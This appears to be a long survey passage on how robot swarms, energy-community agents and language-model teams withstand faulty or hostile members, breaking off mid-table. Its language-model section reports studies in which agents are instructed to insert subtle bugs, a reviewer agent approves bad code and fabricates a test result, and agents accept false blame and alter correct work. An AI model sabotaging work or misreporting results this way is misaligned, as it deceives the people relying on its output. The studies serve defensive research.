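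The majority rule also requires each robot to read eight messages per step instead of one, so the study tested swarms that mixed it with the voter rule. Averaged over all the conditions tested, a swarm in which 20% of the robots used the voter rule did as well as one that used only the majority rule, and its robots read an average of 6.6 messages per step instead of 8. That share fell to 15% when a few zealots also advertised A, an attack meant to stop the swarm from deciding at all. In a swarm of voter-rule robots, converting the first half to the majority rule improves decisions much more per extra message read than converting the rest.

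This saving exists only if robots switch opinions directly. If they become undecided before adopting a new opinion, a mixed swarm no longer matches the accuracy of one that uses only the majority rule. The model also describes a very large swarm in which every robot is equally likely to hear from any other. In a group of ten or twenty robots, chance would also affect the outcome.

An option can also win because its supporters advertise it for longer. Prasetyo, De Masi and colleagues (2021), in *A bio-inspired spatial defence strategy for collective decision making in self-organized swarms*, simulated groups of 100 to 1,000 robots, half favouring red and half blue. The red robots advertised for up to ten times as long as the blue ones, and red won when there was no defence. In the defence, borrowed from stingless bees, every robot that favoured blue stood still, including those that had just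 changed from red.

Standing still failed under the voter rule whenever red had an advantage. Under the majority rule, it let a swarm of 100 break even against a red advantage of about 5 to 1 when each vote covered three robots, 7.5 to 1 with five, and more with seven. Larger swarms in the same arena were less resistant, perhaps because crowding lets red robots get among the stationary blue ones. Prasetyo and colleagues also validated the defence on 20 real robots, with red advertised for about twice as long as blue.

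When the robots advertised both colours equally, standing still made blue win. The defence favours whichever option the stationary robots hold, even if it is the worse one, so a designer has to know in advance which option needs protecting. *Swarm attack* (Primiero, Tuci and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by adjusting how readily a robot changes its information as new reports contradict or support it. But none of these defences identifies the hostile robots, so those robots can keep attacking for as long as the swarm runs.

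### A shared record and a price on reports

To exclude a liar, the robots have to agree on what each of them reported. In *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020) gave every robot in a swarm a copy of a blockchain, a record stored identically on many computers. The computers add entries in batches called blocks. Each block contains a code computed from the previous block, so altering an old entry invalidates everything after it.

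The record also holds a program called a smart contract, which runs identically on every copy. It can do a controller's work, such as averaging reports and discarding bad ones, without putting any single robot in control. Because all the robots share the record, a Byzantine robot that posts to it has to tell everyone the same thing.

In the test, robots estimated what share of a floor's tiles was white. Byzantine robots can make agreement impossible under classical consensus protocols, but the robots with the shared record could still agree.

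*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) adds a requirement that robots deposit tokens to submit an estimate. The smart contract rewards robots whose estimates are within 10 percentage points of the swarm's current average, and gives the others nothing. A robot that keeps submitting estimates outside that range eventually runs out of tokens and can no longer report. In experiments with real robots and with more than 100 simulated ones, the swarms neutralised their harmful members without human help.

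The method works best when the swarm's first members are honest. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, tested it in simulation with eight initial robots estimating how much of a floor was white. The correct answer was 25%. When a new robot that always reported 0% joined every two minutes, the swarm still converged on the right figure. When half of the original eight were Byzantine and only honest robots joined later, it failed because the average had already fallen towards zero and the contract treated the newcomers' correct reports as outliers.

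Every robot can read the contract, so a cleverer liar can exploit the 10-point limit by reporting a figure 9 points below the current average, which the contract accepts and rewards. Suppose the honest robots all report 25%. If a third of the accepted reports come from such liars, the average settles 4.5 points too low, and if half do, 9 points too low. If slightly more than half do, the honest reports fall outside the limit and the honest robots start losing their deposits.

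*Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) reports a similar weakness in swarms that train a shared model. Byzantine robots that sent models following the current training trend earned more tokens than honest robots, especially when there were three or more Byzantine robots.

*Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) relied less on closeness to the average and more on how much of the swarm takes part. Twelve real robots had to agree on the colour of a landmark marked as valuable. The contract grouped similar readings into proposals, and decided on a proposal only after robots had made two thirds of the deposits possible for the whole swarm. The majority, weighted by deposits, then won. Attackers with less than a third of the tokens cannot block such a decision by staying silent or supply half of the deposits behind it.

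In 160 trials, one to four robots attacked. Depending on the trial, they made false reports, stayed silent, did both, or physically got in the other robots' way. The swarm rejected every false proposal. With up to three attackers, it was as accurate as with none, and its error stayed below 20 units on a colour scale where black and white are about 440 apart. A plain average of all the reports had a large error when attackers lied.

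Four attackers among twelve robots is one more than the generals' bound allows, so a single honest robot's mistake could change the result in their favour. This happened in 5 of 400 longer simulated trials, all with four attackers, who ended up with more than 60% of the tokens. In the other 395, the attackers' share of tokens shrank as the swarm reached more agreements. The average time to agree fell from 6 minutes to 3.7 as they lost influence.

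The contract cannot distinguish a robot that stays silent on purpose from one with a broken wheel, so it treats them alike. After each decision it can issue new tokens to the robots in the majority, which reduces the silent robots' share. It is less effective against physical attacks. Three or four attackers could form a wall in front of the landmark, and they lost tokens more slowly than attackers that only lied.

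### Slow blocks and split swarms

The shared record makes the swarm slower. In the system that Zakir and colleagues used, the robots add blocks at least 15 seconds apart. The interval is often longer, because the robots can communicate only within 13 centimetres and the one due to write the next block may be out of reach. A vote that stays open for five blocks therefore takes at least 75 seconds. In the landmark trials, one or two attackers raised the time to agreement by less than half, but three or four raised it sharply.

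Only the original members write blocks, and after writing one, a robot has to wait until more than half of the others have written theirs before writing another. If nine of 12 writers become separated from the other three, the nine can continue, but the three soon have to stop. If the swarm splits six and six, each side can add at most six blocks before both records stop growing.

When separated robots meet again, their copies of the chain may differ. In the software that Pacheco, Strobel and colleagues (2024) describe in *Toychain*, each block has a weight of 2 if the robot whose turn it was wrote it and 1 otherwise. The robot whose chain has the lower total weight finds the last block that both chains share, replaces everything after it with the other robot's blocks, and returns the dropped entries to a queue. A vote that had counted on one side of the split may therefore stop counting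 until some robot writes it into a new block.

Delays like these are tolerable when surveying a floor, but they would be much harder to accept when steering, where an instruction that arrives a minute late is useless.

### Voting robots out

Tokens limit what a liar can report but do not remove it from the swarm. Zakir and colleagues let the robots vote to remove members. New robots enter automatically, without a vote, but mainly when a removal opens places for them. This limits how fast an attacker can flood the swarm with false identities.

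A new robot can contribute estimates immediately, but it can vote only after enough of its estimates have been accepted (one in some runs, ten in others). About every eight minutes, each robot looks for suspects. Honest robots first check whether three or more members have reported nearly the same figure, which suggests collusion. If not, they look for outliers. If enough robots ask for a vote, each eligible robot submits a list of suspects, and the contract removes any robot that is on at least half of the lists and has at least five votes. The Byzantine robots also vote, naming the members whose estimates are closest to the average.

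Each robot can keep its method of finding suspects private, so liars cannot look up the detection threshold and stay just within it. In these tests, though, all the honest robots used the same method.

Each simulation ran for an hour, with ten runs per setting. All three experiments began with 12 robots. In the second and third, more robots joined after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes.

| Byzantine robots at the start | Newcomers | Probation of ten estimates | Probation of one estimate |
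| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 4 | 3 per removal, half of them Byzantine on average | Found more of the liars that stay within 9 points of the average | Removed more honest robots |
| None | 2 per removal, all Byzantine | Byzantine share reached 80%, then fell below 33% | Byzantine share reached 100% and stayed high |
| None | 2 per removal, half of them Byzantine on average | Almost no clever liars left, and a swarm nearly twice its original size | More liars left |

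In the first experiment, the clever liars remained at about a third of the swarm under either probation, and the swarm's estimate stayed within 5 points of the truth, about the error expected from the earlier arithmetic. The vote therefore kept the error steady but did not remove the liars who caused it.

In the second experiment, the experimenters added two Byzantine robots for each one the swarm removed. With the short probation, the newcomers could soon vote out the original robots. Only the originals write blocks, so losing them could stall the record and prevent further votes. The longer probation prevented this, but the swarm recovered in the last 15 minutes, when the experimenters had stopped adding Byzantine robots. The result shows that the swarm can remove Byzantine robots after an attack ends, but it is weaker evidence that the swarm could withstand a continuing attack.

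Honest robots also lost their places, particularly in the third experiment. As a swarm converges, honest estimates become more alike and start to look like collusion. Runs with real robots, starting with eight and stopping at 24, progressed similarly to matching simulations, but each of the four combinations of liar and probation had only one run.

### A brain that the robots can replace

A leader can coordinate a swarm faster than a vote can, but the swarm must be able to survive losing it. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024) built a hierarchy that robots set up themselves and rearrange as they go. The robot at the top, called the brain, communicates only with the robots directly below it, which pass its instructions down and send sensor information back up.

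Every robot starts as the brain of a group of one, with a map of its target structure. When two groups meet, their brains compare a measure of quality, such as group size, and the lower-scoring brain becomes a subordinate of the other. The higher-scoring brain gives each robot below it the relevant part of the map, and that robot recruits others to fill it.

If the brain fails, the nearest robot automatically takes its place. It keeps the same mission and target structure, so the group does not have to start again. The other robots move up or across to fill the gap, and a robot that joins later takes a vacant position. The same procedure is used when a robot lower in the hierarchy fails.

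Zhu and colleagues tested this with drones and ground robots:

| What failed | Robots | Result |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One robot, including the brain | Real | Another robot took over, and the group recruited a replacement |
| One or more robots, with no replacements | Real, 5 trials | The mission continued whenever at least one drone and one ground robot still worked |
| Each robot with a probability of one third or two thirds, brain included | 65 simulated, 100 trials | The surviving robots that were not stuck regrouped in every trial |
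| All vision or all communication, for 0.5, 1 or 30 seconds | 65 simulated, 300 trials | The group re-formed and continued, leaving behind at most three robots |

Losing a drone did more damage than losing a ground robot, because it could cut off the ground robots below it in the hierarchy. Larger groups also had more trouble forming a single hierarchy. In simulation, groups of up to 125 robots always succeeded, but about 5% of trials ran out of time in groups of roughly 125 to 220, and about 20% in groups of 220 to 250.

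### Sweeping a floor under five kinds of control

Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues (2024), in *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs*, compared this kind of hierarchy with four alternatives. Eight simulated ground robots had to visit every part of a floor 4 metres square, scattered with small obstacles. They worked under one of these arrangements:

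- In the random walk, each robot wandered independently.
- With beacons, the robots also wandered, but stationary drones told them to leave crowded areas.
- In the hybrid formation, several drones organised as a self-organizing nervous system led the robots across the floor in a line.
- In the centralised formation, a single drone that could see the whole floor led the line.
- In the predetermined sweep, a single drone guided each robot along a path planned in advance.

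In some trials, two, four or six of the ground robots stopped moving early in the sweep. The table gives the average share of the floor covered by the end of a sweep, over 50 trials for each setting:

| Arrangement | No failures | 2 failed | 4 failed | 6 failed | Time steps with no failures |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Random walk | 93.5% | 90.9% | 82.0% | 60.6% | 7,624 |
| Beacons | 92.4% | 88.8% | 80.5% | 53.6% | 7,612 |
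| Hybrid formation | 100% | 81.0% | 61.7% | 41.8% | 4,101 |
| Centralised formation | 100% | 81.0% | 61.7% | 41.9% | 4,101 |
| Predetermined | 100% | 79.4% | 58.6% | 38.1% | 3,392 |

When Jamshidpey and colleagues compared coverage after equal times, the more centralised arrangements did as well as the decentralised one or better, apart from occasional dips by the hybrid formation. With six failures, all five arrangements performed about equally. The decentralised robots seem to cope much better with failures when each run is left to finish, but they also took far longer. They kept sweeping until they stopped finding new ground, and a wandering robot can eventually cover the ground a failed one missed. The formations made one pass and left the failed robots' strips unswept.

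The formations could also have done better than the table suggests, because the drones did not change their routes after a failure. A leader that noticed a gap in the line could go back and cover it. With 16 working ground robots, the formations still covered the whole floor, while the wandering robots reached about 98% and spent more of their time on ground that others had already covered.

The drones themselves never failed in these tests, so the tests did not address the usual objection to centralised control, which is that the leader might fail. The hybrid and centralised formations performed almost identically, so the comparison does not show whether a replaceable leader is worth having. The evidence for one comes from separate tests by Zhu and colleagues, in which the leaders, or "brains", did fail.

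### Silent leaders and lying leaders

Those brains failed by shutting down. None of the fault tests included a brain that stayed on and sent false information or harmful instructions. A swarm that can replace a brain after it shuts down may still have no way to detect one that is misleading it.

A silent brain is easy to detect because the robots next to it stop receiving messages. A lying brain keeps sending messages that look normal, so a follower can detect the lie only by checking their content against another source. In these experiments the ground robots had almost nothing to check against, since they used no sensors of their own and relied on information from the drones.

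In the tile-counting swarms, many robots measured the same floor and could compare their results. An order such as "turn left" is harder to judge, because it may look wrong to a robot at one edge of the group but be right given what the brain knows from the other side. If followers replaced the brain whenever an order looked odd, they would lose much of the benefit of having one, and a hostile robot could provoke replacements.

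When two groups merge, the brain with the higher quality score leads the merged group, and each brain scores itself. In the experiments, all the robots ran the same program and none misreported its score. A robot that overstated its score could presumably win the lead, and the procedure for replacing failed brains would not remove it.

Zakir and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with brains that serve limited terms and a recall vote on the shared record if one underperforms or turns out to be Byzantine. They have not built this system. The voters would need evidence about the brain that did not come through it, and a rule for whether to keep obeying it during the vote, which takes more than a minute in the existing system.

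## An energy community under false data attack

One part of a system can detect an agent that sends false data, and another part can cut it off. Frost and Nieße (2026), in *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints*, examined where each task is best placed. They simulated an energy community, a neighbourhood that tries to use as much of its own electricity as it can.

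Each agent in the community runs a wind turbine, a solar installation, a battery or a household. The agents plan together how much power each will produce, store or use. They send one another power values and adjust their own schedules in response, until the negotiation settles or time runs out. In the false data injection attack, one compromised agent sends false power values.

Suppose the wind agent promises 8 kilowatts when its turbine can deliver only 1. The other agents plan around 7 kilowatts that don't exist, and a battery that could have covered the gap may stay idle.

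Frost and Nieße add two components to the community. An observer monitors the agents and reports unusual behaviour, and a controller acts on the report. The community can plan its power without them, so they intervene only when something goes wrong.

### What an observer has to read

Privacy rules may keep a household's data from leaving the house, so it matters how much an observer needs to see. Frost and Nieße (2025), in *The Role of Architectures and Information Availability for Anomaly Detection*, compared four observers. The central one covered the whole community and the per-agent one covered a single agent. The other two covered groups, either all the wind units or a random mixture of devices. Each observer worked at four levels of access, and each level added to the one before:

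1. Who sent a message, and when.
2. Message delays and the amount of traffic.
3. The contents of the messages, including the power values.
4. The technical limits of the devices.

The detector was a neural network that had learned to reconstruct normal messages, and it raised an alarm when it reconstructed a message badly. The data comprised 540,000 messages from normal operation and 60,000 from a period when one wind agent was compromised, of which about 1% were false. Converted from the published rates, these are the results for every 100 false messages:

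| Observer | Level 2 (no contents) | Level 3 (contents) | Level 4 (contents and device limits) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Central | 67 caught, about 600 false alarms | 58 caught, 17 false alarms | 60 caught, 19 false alarms |
| Per-agent | 36 caught, about 200 false alarms | 80 caught, 8 false alarms | 89 caught, 9 false alarms |
| Grouped by device type | 76 caught, about 510 false alarms | 47 caught, 4 false alarms | 52 caught, 5 false alarms |
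| Grouped at random | 70 caught, about 150 false alarms | 47 caught, 8 false alarms | 49 caught, no false alarms |

No observer was reliable without reading the message contents. Some caught most of the false messages, but only by raising several false alarms for each one. When observers could read the contents, the per-agent observer did best, probably because it had to learn only one agent's behaviour. It can also read private data without sending it anywhere.

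The comparison may have favoured the per-agent observer, because Frost and Nieße assigned it to the compromised agent. False messages make up a larger share of that agent's messages than of the whole community's. In her doctoral dissertation, *Communication Robustness in Cyber-Physical Energy Systems based on Controlled Self-Organization*, Frost (2026) corrected for this by keeping the share of false messages below 1% for every observer. The per-agent observer was still the only one to give satisfactory results.

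Those results covered only some of the false values. Frost varied their size and the device whose agent was compromised. No observer reliably detected the smallest ones, which ranged up to 20 times the true value. Even 20 times the true value can be very little power, because a turbine in light wind may schedule almost none. False values for batteries were hard to detect even at 80 to 100 times the true value, and more than two thirds of the alarms were false. Batteries both take in and give out power, so their normal values vary widely.

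A central observer may still be useful against other attacks. In earlier work that Frost describes, a malicious agent kept requesting power it didn't need. Per-agent observers were better at detecting requests sent every minute, while a central observer was better at detecting those sent every 15 minutes. Frost and Nieße therefore proposed a multi-level observer, with per-agent observers reading message contents and a central one monitoring traffic.

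When Frost merged the two outputs for the false-data attack, detection got steadily worse as she gave the central observer more weight. In a later test, she gave the central observer simpler checks instead, such as whether an agent had stopped replying.

### Three ways to cut off the bad agent

A central controller draws up a new communication network without the bad agent and sends it to all the agents. It also has a record of what each agent does, so it can give the bad agent's task to another. Excluding the agent without replacing it would waste the turbine it runs, which may still be working perfectly even though an attacker has taken over the agent.

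A decentralised controller belongs to one agent and has information only about that agent's neighbours. It stops sending messages to the bad agent, removes the bad agent's values from its records and warns its neighbours. They do the same, until the warning has spread across the community. Reassigning the bad agent's task is harder, because the neighbours may not know what it was doing. In a wind farm, for instance, another agent that runs the same type of device might be able to take over.

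In a multi-level controller, the local controller warns its neighbours and reports to a central controller, which sends out the new network and reassigns the task.

In the 2026 experiment, the community ran normally until step 20, when the attack began. The controller became active at step 36. Frost and Nieße compared each measure with its highest and lowest values in normal operation, and reported results for the central and decentralised controllers:

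| Measure | During the attack | Central controller active | Decentralised controller active |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Quality of the plan | Outside the normal range | Back within the range | Back within the range |
| Time taken to plan | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Number of messages | Normal | Normal | Occasional peaks above the range |

Both controllers repaired the plan, but the decentralised one needed extra messages to spread its warnings. The planning times are not very informative, because the agents stop negotiating at a fixed time limit whether or not they have found the best plan. The experiment also does not show which controller would isolate an attacker sooner, since both started at step 36.

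Frost later tested all three controllers in a community of 20 agents. When the controllers could take the same actions, she found no statistically significant difference in plan quality. The difference in message counts was also less clear than in the earlier experiment. The attack pushed the counts outside the normal range. They stayed outside it under every controller when the bad agent was excluded, but returned to normal when its task was reassigned. However, Frost had assumed that agents running the same type of device knew about each other, which gave the decentralised controller information it might not have in practice.

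Frost also found that, even with no controller, many final plans had normal scores but relied on power that the compromised agent's device could not supply. An operator who monitored only the score could miss the attack. She therefore checked separately whether every device could do what the plan required, and the plans passed under all three controllers.

In these experiments, detection worked best close to the agent, while isolation and repair were simplest from the centre. The evidence for this is narrow. The false-data tests used one simulated community, with one compromised agent at a time and one kind of false data. Frost also tested a second application with up to 150 agents, but there up to half of them shut down or sent zeros rather than plausible false data. The observers were always honest, and no agent deliberately made a false accusation against another.

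### When the warning is the lie

An attacker could exploit the decentralised controller by sending false warnings about other agents instead of false power values. If one of 20 agents warns its neighbours about each of the other 19, and every agent believes the warnings and passes them on, the honest agents will cut each other off. A single warning about the largest battery might do enough damage, and would look much less suspicious.

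An attacker that has taken over an agent may also control the detection observer running beside it. A central controller can compare several reports before it acts, but if the controller is compromised, it could exclude any agent by sending out a new network.

False accusations can also come from honest observers. If 1% of the messages are false, the per-agent observer's results at level 4 imply about nine false alarms per 9,900 honest messages. With such an observer on every agent, the 60,000 messages in the 2025 test would set off about 50 false alarms. A controller that excluded an agent after one alarm would soon remove honest agents. Frost says agents should check whether an exclusion is justified, but she studied this only briefly.

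One remedy is to require several accusers. In *A Distributed Secure Outsourcing Scheme for Solving Linear Algebraic Equations* (2015), a group of computers expels a member only if more than one alarm names it in the same round. In *A Distributed Trust Management Framework for Detecting Malicious Packet Dropping Nodes* (2010), a design for wireless networks, an alarm starts a vote among the devices that have recently dealt with the accused. The two-alarm rule stops a lone liar from expelling anyone, but two liars working together still can. A liar that only one honest agent has caught also stays in the group under this rule.

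Another approach gives more weight to agents whose past reports proved correct. *A Survey of Distributed Intrusion Detection Approaches* points out that an agent can exploit this by behaving well until the others trust it and then lying.

An accusation can do harm even if nobody excludes the accused agent. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies language-model agents that damage correct work when falsely accused. In the tests, the agent cannot reach the evidence that would clear it. It should ask for that evidence and leave the work alone, but it may accept the blame and change correct work.

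### Blocking both the accuser and the accused

*Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule for robot swarms that limits the damage from false accusations without working out who is telling the truth. The paper assumes that honest robots accuse only Byzantine robots, so if robot A accuses robot B, at least one of them must be Byzantine.

The robots pass on every accusation, so all the honest ones eventually have the same list. Each robot then selects as many accuser–accused pairs as possible, using no robot twice, and ignores the observations of both robots in each pair. Every pair contains at least one liar, so the rule never blocks more honest robots than there are liars.

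In the example, seven robots numbered 0 to 6 are tracking a target, and robots 1 and 6 report false positions. Robot 0 goes to the position that robot 1 reported, finds nothing and accuses it. Robot 5 does the same with robot 6. Robot 3 can see the real target and accuses both 1 and 6. The rule picks the pairs 0–1 and 3–6, which blocks robots 1 and 6 but also the honest robots 0 and 3. Robots 2, 4 and 5 remain trusted. Robots 0 and 3 still follow the target and pass messages on, but the others ignore their reported sightings.

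In the energy community, the agent that accused all 19 others would appear in every accusation. The rule can use that agent in only one pair, so the rule would block the liar and one honest agent, leaving 18 agents. The community would have to reassign two tasks but would keep working.

The swarm can block every liar only if, for any group of liars, at least as many honest robots have accused someone in that group. If robot 3 had been the only accuser in the example, the rule could have paired it with robot 1 or robot 6 but not both, and the other liar would have stayed trusted. The robots also need signed identities that an attacker can't multiply, and enough links for accusations to spread even when liars refuse to pass them on. Unlike agents that discard extreme values, the robots don't need to know in advance how many liars to expect.

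The assumption that honest agents accuse only liars is the hardest to meet in the energy community. A robot can check a reported position by going there, but the energy observers can only flag a message as unusual. Even when the per-agent observer could read message contents, about one in eleven of its alarms was false. If one honest agent accuses another by mistake, the rule may block both without removing any liar.

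A community could investigate such alarms but accept an accusation only with firmer proof, such as a promise that exceeds the turbine's maximum output. But privacy rules may prevent the neighbours from knowing that maximum, and a liar could stay below it.

Signed messages can settle some disputes. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents signed every message so that an auditor could later reconstruct who sent what. As with the generals' signed orders, two conflicting messages for the same step of a task expose the agent that signed them. But if a receiver complains that a message arrived with an invalid signature, the auditor can't tell whether the sender broke the rules or the receiver is lying, so it suspects both.

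In the energy community, signatures would not expose an agent that sent everyone the same false figure. The method Laws and colleagues use also depends on an auditor that everyone trusts and on malicious agents not working together.

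## Language-model teams with one faulty member

Members of language-model teams exchange code, translations and arguments, and can often check another's work only by redoing much of it. This makes checking harder than in the energy community, where an observer could compare a promised power value with the device's limits. The harm one faulty member does therefore depends on whether another member rechecks its work and has the power to correct it.

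### Six teams with one bad worker

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests six published designs for teams of language models, with one member of each team made faulty. It sorts the designs into three arrangements. In a linear team, each agent hands its work to the next. In a flat team, the agents exchange messages as equals. In a hierarchical team, some agents discuss the work while another directs them or judges the result.

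| Team | Arrangement | Members | Faulty member | Who gives the final answer |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| MetaGPT | Linear | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 3 | Coder | Tester |
| Camel | Flat | 2 | Assistant, which does the work | User, which gives the instructions |
| SPP | Flat | 2 to 5 roles played by one model | Programmer | AI assistant |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 3 | One of two debaters | Judge |
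| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 4 | Solver | Critic |

The faults were introduced in two ways. In the first, a language model rewrote one agent's role description so that the agent would still do its job but add errors that are hard to notice. In the second, the agent itself worked normally, but software intercepted its messages and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences in each with wrong ones. The other agents had no warning in either case.

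The teams wrote short programs, answered arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translated ambiguous sentences and judged which of two chatbot answers was better. Each task has a score from 0 to 100, and these are the averages:

| | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-3.5, no fault | 55.6 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5, rewritten role | 38.2 | 43.9 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5, altered messages | 38.3 | 40.3 | 48.1 |
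| GPT-4o, no fault | 67.2 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, rewritten role | 30.1 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o, altered messages | 44.1 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
| Average fall | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

Huang and colleagues report the average drops in score as percentages, but the figures are points on the 0–100 scale. Compared with teams without a faulty member, scores fell by about 39% in linear teams, 17% in flat teams and 9% in hierarchical teams.

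Their explanation is that the agent at the top of a hierarchy receives several versions of the same work. The judge in MAD receives both debaters' answers, so a wrong answer from one comes with a competing answer from the other. An agent in a chain receives only the version that the previous agent passed on.

When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.1 70B, the hierarchical teams again lost the least, but the ranking of the flat and linear teams was less consistent. When messages were altered, the flat teams lost 40 points and the linear teams lost 35.

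### A bad worker under a sound judge

In the main comparison, the faulty member of a hierarchical team was always a debater or a solver, never the judge. The 5.5-point fall therefore measures how much a faulty debater or solver harms a team whose judge is sound. A corrupt judge could ignore both debaters, much as a compromised hub in a star network can mislead all its leaves.

A few smaller tests suggest that faulty agents do more harm when they give instructions than when they carry them out. On the programming problems, Camel scored 29.3 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 with a faulty user agent. MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, which works at the start of the chain.

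Huang and colleagues also corrupted two members of AgentVerse at once, on the arithmetic questions. With rewritten roles, the team scored 16 when only the solver was faulty, 14 when the solver and critic were faulty, and 2 when the solver and planner were faulty. With altered messages, the corresponding scores were 20, 14 and 12, so the faulty planner did less damage. There were only 50 questions, so a 2-point gap represents one question.

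The systems representing the three arrangements differ in their prompts and procedures as well as in who talks to whom. Self-collaboration and SPP can only write code, so on the other three tasks MetaGPT is the only linear system and Camel the only flat one. Camel has only two members, so the faulty one is half the team and a majority vote is impossible.

A fairer test compared two teams of four on the arithmetic questions, one arranged as a star and the other fully connected. The star's score fell from 36 to 30 when one member's role was rewritten and to 28 when messages were altered. The fully connected team's score fell from 28 to 20 and 16 respectively. The star scored higher throughout, but its fall was smaller by only one question with the rewritten role and two with altered messages.

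GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are far weaker than the models people use in late 2026, and the results already differed between the two. GPT-3.5 agents with a rewritten role tended to lose track of it and correct their errors when other agents asked. GPT-4o agents kept to the role better, and performance in linear teams fell by 37 points, compared with 17 for GPT-3.5.

### Which tasks suffered, and when errors helped

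Averaged over all the teams, a faulty member lowered scores by 22.6 points on programming, 9.9 on arithmetic, 5.4 on judging answers and 4.7 on translation. One wrong line can make a whole program fail, whereas one clumsy sentence barely affects a translation score. The gap between programming and arithmetic is partly due to the teams' lower initial scores on arithmetic. Without a faulty member, they averaged only 42 on arithmetic, so they lost almost a quarter of their score, compared with nearly a third on programming.

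The small fall in translation scores is weak evidence of resilience. When Huang and colleagues rewrote the role of a GPT-3.5 agent working alone, its translation score stayed at 68.42. Either the agent made no errors or the scoring missed them, so a team would have had no measured errors to withstand.

One faulty member more than cancelled the benefit of working as a team. With GPT-4o, teams without a faulty member averaged 65.8, compared with 60.5 for a single agent. With one faulty member, the average fell to 57.2 or 50.3, depending on the type of fault.

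In some cases, though, the errors improved the team's work. The largest gain was 12.1%, for MAD judging answers with GPT-3.5, and nearly all the gains came from altered messages. In one example, a Camel agent wrote a Fibonacci function containing a mistake, and the software added another. The second agent noticed the added mistake and asked for a correction, and the first agent then fixed both. Huang and colleagues also suggest that a strange message can help debaters who have started repeating themselves.

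Teams cope better with obvious errors because these prompt checking. Self-collaboration runs its code through a compiler, which rejects invalid syntax. Syntax errors therefore lowered its score by less than 1 point, while errors in what the code did lowered it by 35. In another test, a fifth of the faulty agent's messages contained errors. Raising the share of wrong lines in those messages from 40% to 60% slightly improved the results of three of the six teams.

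### A checker at the end of the chain

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the weaker arrangements. The Challenger is an addition to every agent's role description that lets it question the work it receives. All the agents run on the same model, so a tester usually knows enough to spot a coder's mistake, but its role may not allow it to object. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds. These are Self-collaboration's scores on the programming problems:

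| Fault | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten role | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The two remedies together recovered 96% of the loss from the rewritten role and 93% of the loss from altered messages. The 96% figure is the study's headline result for its remedies, but it comes from one team on one task. The Inspector also centralises the team's communication, because every message passes through an agent that can change it, so a corrupt Inspector would do more harm than the original fault.

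McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, kept the chain and added a correction stage at the end. In their version of MetaGPT, a product manager, an architect, a project manager and an engineer work on a programming problem in turn. A reviewer then writes a report, but no agent acts on it, so the engineer's code is the team's answer. In the corrected version, another agent, the fixer, receives the report and rewrites the code if the reviewer found a problem.

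They then replaced the engineer with a saboteur that had instructions to insert subtle bugs. All members of a team ran on the same model, so the saboteur and the fixer were equally capable. The table shows the share of 164 problems solved by six of the ten models. Model size is in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model:

| Model | No saboteur | Saboteur, no fixer | Saboteur and fixer |
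| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 62.8% | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 84.1% | 56.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 84.1% | 60.4% | 81.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 84.1% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 91.5% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 97.6% | 43.9% | 97.0% |

Larger models were generally better at both inserting bugs and repairing them. A small model often fails to write a working program whatever its instructions, so telling it to insert bugs changes little. A larger model can write the program and put a plausible bug in it. The same ability lets another copy of the model find and repair the bug. With the largest Qwen model, the saboteur lowered the team's score by 53.7 points without a fixer and by 0.6 points with one.

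McAllister and colleagues conclude that the weakness Huang and colleagues found in linear teams may come from the lack of a correction stage rather than from the chain itself. Self-collaboration recovered with the Challenger alone, which also supports this explanation because the Challenger adds no agents or links.

The problems were short, however, and the largest Qwen team solved nearly all of them without a saboteur. An uncorrupted fixer could therefore have written almost every program from scratch, whatever the saboteur gave it. No single agent could redo everyone's work at the last step of a large software project, where McAllister and colleagues expect subtle bugs to be harder to catch. Their saboteur also did not adapt to the reviewer, and they never corrupted the fixer, which makes the final changes.

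Even on short problems, 19 sabotaged programs got through the correction stage with models of at least 9 billion parameters. In 11 cases, the reviewer reported a problem but the fixer failed to repair it. In seven, the reviewer approved the bad code after reading it without running any tests, and in one of these it made up a test result. In the last case, the reviewer described the bug correctly, but the software that processed its report misread the verdict as an approval and skipped the fixer. Running tests would help with the seven wrong approvals if the tests covered the cases that the bug affects.

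### Ordinary errors with and without a centre

Kim and colleagues measured how teams handle mistakes made by agents that are not hostile. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six sets of tasks included financial analysis, web research, office work and software repair.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Trace-level error amplification |
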